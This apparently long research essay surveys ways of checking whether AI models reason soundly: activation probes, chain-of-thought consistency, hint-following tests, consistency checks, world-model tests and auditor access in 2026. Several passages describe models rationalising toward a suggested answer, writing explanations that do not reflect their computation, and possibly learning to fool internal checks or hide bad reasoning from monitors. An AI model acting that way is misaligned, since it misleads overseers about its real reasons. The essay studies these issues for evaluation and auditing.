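The steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so the altered activations could have produced the false claim about Messi, and that claim could then have produced the answer. The experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model's usual reasoning has no effect.

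An early answer can also be well reasoned. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally identified Texas and then Austin, without writing out the steps. If a probe can read the answer early, an examiner should be wary of treating the chain of thought as the model's reasons, but still has to check whether the computation behind the early answer was sound.

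### Easy questions and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, read the model's activations with probes, interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had another language model guess the answer from the text so far. They tested these methods on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and several smaller models.

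On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, while the reader of the text matched it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. When Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model wrote 68% less on MMLU and 33% less on GPQA-Diamond, with little or no loss of accuracy.

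The forced answers are useful because a powerful probe might solve part of the question itself. Goodfire's best probes, which combine activations from many positions in the text, averaged about 88% accuracy on MMLU. Simple probes that read a single position reached at most 32%, when guessing would give 25%. But the models also gave the right answers when forced to respond early, so the information was available to them.

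Larger models settled on answers to the MMLU questions earlier than smaller ones, which suggests that the timing depends on how hard a question is for the particular model. The written reasoning also partly reflected the probe's readings. Responses with very high probe confidence contained half as many expressions such as "Wait" as those with lower confidence, although a single "Wait" did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's reading.

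Multi-step arithmetic seems to resemble the harder questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, cite work by Kudo and colleagues as evidence that models work out some arithmetic answers as they write. In the evidence so far, models tend to settle on an answer before they write when the question involves recall, anachronisms or social judgements. They tend to work out hard science questions, logical deductions and multi-step arithmetic at least partly in writing. The sport questions fall in between.

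### Reasoning towards a suggested answer

An early answer is more worrying if someone else supplied it. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. A model that picks the hinted option may have followed the hint, which they call motivated reasoning, or it may have picked that option anyway. They distinguished the two by checking what the model answered without the hint. They also set aside cases where a keyword search found the hint mentioned in the chain of thought.

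They then compared probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the whole chain of thought and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. A probe on activations from before the model started writing did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A probe on activations from the end of the writing did better, by a clear margin for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a smaller one for Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment with Qwen-3-8B, another probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, as if the model had returned to the hint when answering.

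This test confounds the model's reasons with whether its answer is right, even though the answer matches the hint in both kinds of case. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option, so most of the hints were wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint, and hints are equally likely to change its mind on every question. When it picks a hinted option that it would have chosen anyway, it is right 80% of the time. When a hint makes it switch, it is right only about 7% of the time, because its original answer must have been wrong and the hint must point to the correct one of the other three options. A probe that perfectly detected whether answers were right, and nothing else, would then separate the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.87.

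The real probes may have detected more than that. Researchers could test this by comparing only cases where the hint pointed to the right answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave the difference between correct and misleading hints to later work.

The comparison with GPT-5-nano also gives the probes an advantage. The researchers trained the probes on labelled examples but gave GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, only instructions. They also excluded the texts that mentioned the hint, which a reader would find easiest.

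### Signals of errors that the model does not report

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* looks for signs of any kind of mistake. At the end of the written reasoning, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new maths problems, but only 0.80 on another sample of 89. For four other models, the AUROC on new problems ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The text gave little warning of mistakes, since the confidence ratings the researchers asked for averaged 4.55 out of five for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

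They then tried to use the signal to correct the mistakes, in four ways:

- They subtracted the direction that the probe associates with errors from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and at the strongest setting it fell by six for the smaller of two models.
- They had the model solve each problem several times and kept the solution that the probe rated best. With 12 attempts, Qwen2.5-3B reached 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems.
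- They asked the model to revise its work. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and revising only the answers that were actually wrong raised it by one.
- They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing them outright cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new activations cut it to zero.

The paper compares the signal to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. The failed copying is weak evidence for this, because activations from one text may not work in another, whatever they represent. Smaller changes have sometimes worked. Zhao and colleagues fixed two errors by adjusting a single feature for each, and on a small set of problems in this study, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These successes are too few to establish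 that the signal drives the reasoning, though the failures don't rule it out.

A check of reasons is useful even if all it does is detect bad reasoning. The bigger limitation is that the researchers labelled each solution by its final answer, so the probe's high score doesn't show how it would rate a bad argument for a right answer.

The study did not try training a model to respond to the probe, though this might work better than intervening afterwards. But training a model against an internal check can make the check less reliable, because the model may learn to produce the desired reading without reasoning any better.

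### What activations add to the output

Reading a model's activations requires far more access than reading its text, so it matters whether the activations reveal anything that the text does not. In *Hidden Error Awareness*, a classifier using only the text of the first reasoning step reached an AUROC of 0.59, while a probe of the model's activations reached 0.787. But the classifier relied on weighted word counts, and better text-based methods have closed most of the gap in other studies.

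*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a model with 2.6 billion parameters on logic puzzles. A probe used the activations over the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each solution, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own words. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the researcher combined those probabilities with basic facts about each question, such as how many steps its proof needs. The combination scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683, so the probe was no better than the combination at comparing answers to different questions.

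The probe did better at comparing answers to the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens reached 72%, and a classifier based on word counts reached 75%, so what the probe detected was mostly available from the text itself.

In a follow-up check on a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually appeared earlier in its text than the right answer did. When it did, the probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly, compared with only 52% otherwise, so it may have detected that the model was rushing. This is one of the few signals here that concern how the model works as well as whether it succeeds. It is still a poor measure of soundness, because a good argument can be short and the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly on school maths problems.

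Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, compared the probe with a much stronger baseline. The baseline combined the text of the question and answer with the model's word probabilities, the consistency of its answers over repeated attempts, and other information that doesn't require activations. They then measured how much adding activations improved on this baseline. The model had to recall the official identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques in one task, and answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity in the other. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

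| Task and model | Output only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

The activations improved on the output by only 0.004, despite a high AUROC of 0.978. In that task, the identifiers that the model had named were almost enough by themselves, with an AUROC of 0.983. The gain on the multiple-choice questions was larger, at 0.039, but it depended on how fully the researchers used the output, and it rose to 0.060 when they left out the model's full response. Li and colleagues point out that a probe's score alone does not establish what the probe adds.

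These comparisons cover both right and wrong answers. Activations might add more to what the text shows when every answer is right, because a model can write the same explanation whichever method it used. A fair test would train a probe on the activations and a classifier on the text, using the same correct answers, each produced by a method the researchers know. Johnston and colleagues' experiment on models with a planted bad method comes close, but their detectors may have recognised the cue for that method rather than the method itself.

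*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests whether probes can reveal more than whether an answer is right or wrong. In two Qwen3 models, a probe predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier using 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, scored 0.77 to 0.78. The difference was smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that the probe made real use of the activations.

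They also tried to find the step at which a failed solution went wrong, by having the model continue from many points in the solution and looking for the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. With the smaller model, they trained a probe to find this step and ran it ten times. It never beat a rule that picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. Averaging five of the probes beat the rule in one of two versions, so the activations may hold a little information about the step.

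How researchers train a probe also affects what it detects. One probe gave higher scores to solutions that a single step had ruined than to solutions that another attempt could have rescued, while another probe using the same layers did the reverse. The labels for the failing step also count a continuation as a success if it reaches the right number, even by an invalid argument. So even a probe that located this step perfectly would find where the model lost its chance of a right answer, which may not be where its argument went wrong.

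## What can be checked when access to internals is restricted?

Those experiments used models whose weights anyone can download, so the researchers could read the activations. The companies behind the leading commercial models keep both weights and activations private. An outside examiner usually has only the model's answers, sometimes with their probabilities or some of the text the model writes before answering.

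| What the examiner has | Checks it allows | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Comparing answers to related questions; asking for a definition and then for a use of the concept | Any fault that does not change an answer the examiner asks for |
| Answers and their probabilities | Internal coherence maximisation; testing whether a model treats two routes to one place alike | The computation behind the probabilities |
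| The chain of thought | Grading the steps; comparing the text with the answer; editing a step, if the developer permits it | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Activations, to read | Probes; agreement between layers | Whether the model uses what a probe finds |
| Activations and weights, to read and change | Attribution graphs; swapping internal states; a guided search for failures | Which explanation is right, if several fit every intervention |

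### Comparing answers to related questions

An examiner who can't verify an answer may still know how it should relate to another answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The test uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, such as being equal. If a model's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

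The test has been applied to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. The program rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say exactly what rating a difficult position should get, but an amateur can see that some pairs of positions should get the same rating. For example, rotating the board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

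| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions | Rating moves by more than 0.05 | Rating moves by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

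Large failures are rare, but they still occurred on 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

A failed rotation test casts some doubt even on a rating that happens to be right, since the program responded to the board's orientation, which can't matter. But it does not prove the method was unsound. The program examines only a sample of possible continuations, so it may have used the same reasonable method on both boards and missed a strong move on one of them.

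Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. When they asked for the probability of an event and of its negation, the total differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. A harder check, which used Bayes' rule to compare conditional probabilities, found violations of similar size in 58.8% of cases. When the researchers told the model to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation failures fell to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those on Bayes' rule rose to 68.6%. A developer could therefore do well on a known consistency check without making the model more consistent in general.

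### Turning inconsistency into a bet

Failures on different logical rules are hard to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts them on one scale by measuring how much a bettor could gain from each.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and will trade at those prices. A bettor sells the forecaster two tickets, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor owes $1 whatever happens and keeps $0.10. If the two probabilities had summed to less than one, the bettor could have profited by buying both tickets instead.

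Paleka and colleagues use a more elaborate market in which the price moves as the bettor trades. If the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, *V* is about 0.01, the smallest violation the researchers count as a failure. For 0.89 and 0.01, the sum is also 0.10 away from one, but *V* is about 0.057. *V* is larger in the second case because going from 1% to 11% changes the odds much more than going from 50% to 60%.

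"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tests forecasts from several language models against ten rules. One of them, the negation check, requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on 58% of question pairs built from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs built from news articles.

The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across forecasters, average betting losses correlated with average forecasting error at 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. Error rates on MMLU, the general knowledge test, correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38. So the betting measure predicted accuracy only a little better than MMLU did, and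 part of its success probably comes from stronger models doing better at everything.

A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes three of their checks, including negation. Under the conditions they list, it passes seven of the ten. It fails both checks that multiply conditional probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. With the betting measure, those two checks had the strongest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions, so an examiner should prefer checks that a strategy like this fails.

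The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove inconsistencies. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they targeted, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

### Defining a concept and using it

When a pupil defines a haiku correctly, a teacher will usually assume that the pupil can also recognise one. SRI's *Does artificial intelligence really understand us?* describes an early test, from the time of GPT-3, of whether such assumptions hold for AI. Researchers measured whether a model with the relevant background knowledge about a subject, such as mountains, also correctly answered further questions about it.

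Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why exams work for people and may fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every common misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will both define and write haikus incorrectly. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

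Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce its own examples, and to edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and failed about 40% of both the generation and the editing tasks. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

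These results are a reason not to treat a correct definition as evidence of understanding. They do not establish that the failures are unlike human ones, because Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples instead of giving people the same tasks. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

The researchers then had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 had misclassified about 23% of the examples from other sources, so a model can judge its own examples consistently and still misapply the concept to others.

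### Testing for a map of New York

If a model gives good driving directions, it may have learned a map of the city, or it may have learned which turns usually follow which. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests to tell these apart. The tests use the probabilities a model gives to possible next steps and require the examiner to know the true map.

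Correct next steps don't show that a model is tracking the state of a game. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only a question about a nearly full column would reveal that it isn't tracking the board.

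Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random wandering. Given a start and a destination, the model trained on shortest routes without traffic found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then ran two tests. In the first, they took two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with a map should accept the same continuations after both, because the streets leaving an intersection are the same however the taxi got there. In the second, they took routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are legal in only one of these situations, and the researchers measured what share of them the model could identify. The table gives the results in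 per cent.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. An examiner with only that result might have concluded that the model had a map. The tests on continuations required less access to the model but gave a less favourable result.

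The difference affected how well the models handled detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half of the turns replaced, even though it had failed the first test about half the time. So a model that fails one test of this kind can still be useful away from its usual routes, and the ability to tell situations apart seems to have mattered more here.

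The shortest-route model is a good example of a system that is right for a poor reason. Its routes were nearly always correct, and only an unfamiliar situation revealed how little of the street layout it had learned. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4, which solved every three-person seating puzzle they set but often accepted different continuations after two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements. For most subjects, though, an examiner has no complete description of the subject to compare a model with.

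### Checking the written reasoning

When a model shows its chain of thought, an examiner can compare it with the answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) automates this comparison for records of AI safety tests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each record and decides whether the reasoning leads to the answer. It looks for six kinds of fault, including reasoning that reaches a different conclusion from the answer and reasoning too thin to have produced the answer.

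Santano tested the scanner on 60 records, many of them altered to contain a known fault. Its warnings were right 96% of the time, and it found 71% of the faults. But it correctly labelled none of the five cases in which the reasoning contradicted itself.

On unaltered records, the scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of answers, depending on the model and the test. The highest rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about how AI systems are trained. Google provided only summaries of that model's reasoning, so some of the apparent gaps between reasoning and answer may come from omissions in the summaries.

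When the answer is correct, a warning from the scanner suggests that the stated argument isn't what led to it. A pass is much less informative, since the pupil who strikes out the sixes and then adds a valid argument would also pass.

Shukla and colleagues propose a more demanding way to score mathematical reasoning without an answer key. Their score combines four measurements, each between 0 and 1: whether the steps are valid, whether they support the answer, whether repeated attempts reach the same answer, and whether attempts with the same answer use similar reasoning. The score is a weighted geometric mean, so one very low value lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, with equal weights and values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 70 out of 100 and the geometric mean is about 52.

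The procedure measures support by changing one claim in a step and checking whether the answer changes as expected. In the pupil's written argument, for example, an examiner could change "16 goes into 64 four times" to "eight times" and see whether the answer becomes 1/8. If too few valid edits are possible, the procedure gives no score.

This procedure can't show whether the original model used the step that was edited, even though it looks like a causal test. To keep the parts of the procedure independent, Shukla and colleagues require the model that reads the edited steps to come from a different family than the one that wrote them. The second model's answer therefore shows only what the text implies to a new reader, and they don't claim to measure private computation. They have fixed the design of their main study in advance but have not yet reported its results.

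### Changing the question and watching the reasoning

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the question instead of the reasoning. Their method, MATCHA, searches for small additions to the question that leave a model's answer correct but make its explanation wrong. In one question, Joan has nine balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two. After the researchers inserted stray characters, DeepSeek-R1-7B still gave the correct answer, 16, but in its working it counted a fourth person called "Amps-bal" and reached 18.

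MATCHA inserts random tokens into the question. It then uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output, to choose replacements that disturb the explanation more than the answer. Another language model judges whether the new explanation is wrong. Computing gradients requires the weights, so an outsider cannot run MATCHA directly on a closed model.

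The researchers tried the method on GSM8K questions that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly. The answer stayed right but the explanation became wrong in 14.7% of cases, both stayed right in 39.0%, and the answer became wrong in the remaining 46.3%. So about 27% of the answers that stayed right had a faulty explanation. Random insertions alone produced a right answer with a wrong explanation in 10.0% of cases, so an examiner without access to the weights could have found a good part of the effect.

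This experiment may reveal little about a model's reasons, because Jiang and colleagues had the models answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanations cannot have produced the answers. It is good evidence that a correct answer can come with an unreliable explanation, but the computation behind the answer might still have been sound. It is also weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as most reasoning models do.

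### What no test of outputs can settle

Suppose two systems give identical outputs to every query an examiner is allowed to make. Any verdict based on those outputs must be the same for both, so if one system reasons soundly and the other does not, the examiner will be wrong about one of them. Choosing each query in light of earlier replies does not help, because identical replies lead to the same next query. The same argument applies to systems that answer with some randomness, provided that any given series of replies is as likely from one system as from the other.

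The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a machine. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The machine would seem to the person as intelligent as its programmers. Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends on how the system produces it.

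Nobody could build a machine that stores an answer to every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that answers a wide range of new questions must use a method that needs less storage, which is a good reason to think that it does more than retrieve stored answers.

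But a lookup table needs to cover only the questions that the examiner asks. Ten thousand test questions and their answers fit on a phone, and a model trained on a published test may have memorised some of them. Examiners can guard against this by using new questions, but it is harder to guard against a simple method that is unsound. For example, the four fractions that can be simplified correctly by striking out shared digits would not expose that method as unsound.

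The permitted queries often don't include every situation in which people will use the systems, because an examiner can't safely stage a real emergency and people keep finding new uses. Two systems that reason differently could therefore match on every permitted query and still behave differently in use. If the queries did cover every situation, someone who thinks results are enough could argue persuasively that the difference in reasoning does no harm.

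More access helps by letting an examiner make more queries. An examiner who sees only the skull images produced by Kumar and colleagues' two networks can't tell the networks apart, but one who can also plot their neurons' activations can. But more access is useful only if the examiner knows which of the new queries would distinguish a sound method from an unsound one.

### The argument over deeper access

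*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need, at a minimum, to be able to query a system and see its outputs. This access provides concrete evidence about the system, works whatever the system's design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more. With access to a model's internals, auditors can search for failures more effectively, study how the model works, and retrain it to see what it might do after small changes. They also want auditors to see information about how the system was built, such as its training data. When auditors test whether a model is right for the right reasons, the training data could show whether the model was trained on the test questions.

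The experiments above suggest that the benefit of deeper access varies. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only in cases that were already close to 50%. When they used the model's internal attention values to find the fact it weighted most heavily and reworded that one, half of the predictions of no violation were reversed. MATCHA's advantage over random insertions, 14.7% against 10.0%, was much smaller. In chess, a search that used only the program's ratings found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling, so examiners can also gain a lot by using outputs better.

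Developers have reasons to refuse access to a model's internals. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the internal design of a leading model is a valuable trade secret. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw chain of thought. It also wanted to monitor that text for signs of bad behaviour. It argued that monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make the text presentable, and it did not want to show users the text without that training.

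The last argument has some force, because a model trained to write acceptable reasoning may learn to hide bad reasoning. But it only supports keeping the text from the public, and a small number of examiners bound by confidentiality could still be allowed to see it.

Short of full access, a developer can let examiners run agreed tests through a restricted interface, admit them to a secure site, or bind them by contract. For example, an examiner who wanted to repeat the Dallas experiment could submit the two sentences and name the features to exchange, and the developer could return the model's answer without releasing any weights. The examiner would have to trust that the developer ran the test as requested, though including some tests with known results would make this easier to check.

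### Applying results from open models to closed ones

Because outsiders can't inspect the leading models, most published evidence about internal states comes from smaller, open ones. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed for its essay on AI reasoning acknowledged that negative findings on these models may not hold for the newest commercial systems.

Farquhar and colleagues' proof that a coherent probe can track any yes-or-no feature applies whichever model an examiner studies, as does the limit on what identical outputs can reveal. Measured rates carry over much less well to other models or tasks. Zhao and colleagues' classifiers did not transfer well even between tasks on a single model, and in Santano's tests the same model could have about 1% of its answers flagged on one task and 26% on another.

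There is some evidence that particular failures transfer from open models to closed ones. Jiang and colleagues took altered questions that had worked on open models and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and some of them produced the same mismatch between answer and explanation. But success varied with the task and with the open model used to find the alteration, and both commercial models are now old. An examiner can use an open model to choose which tests to run, but still has to run them on the closed model to learn whether it has the fault.

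### What outsiders can see in 2026

The leading developers still withhold raw chains of thought from the public, which can hinder independent researchers. In Santano's study, GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning under the default settings. Other settings would have provided a summary, but Santano could not afford to run the tests again and left the model out.

Selected evaluators have had more access. When METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning is enough for the checks in the third row of the table, but not for probing or swapping internal states.

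In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. How much this helps in checking a model's reasons depends on what the evaluators can access. An evaluator who could read only answers and logs could not trace the causal route to an answer inside the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, either to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act does not give the same right to independent researchers, who still depend on what developers choose to share.
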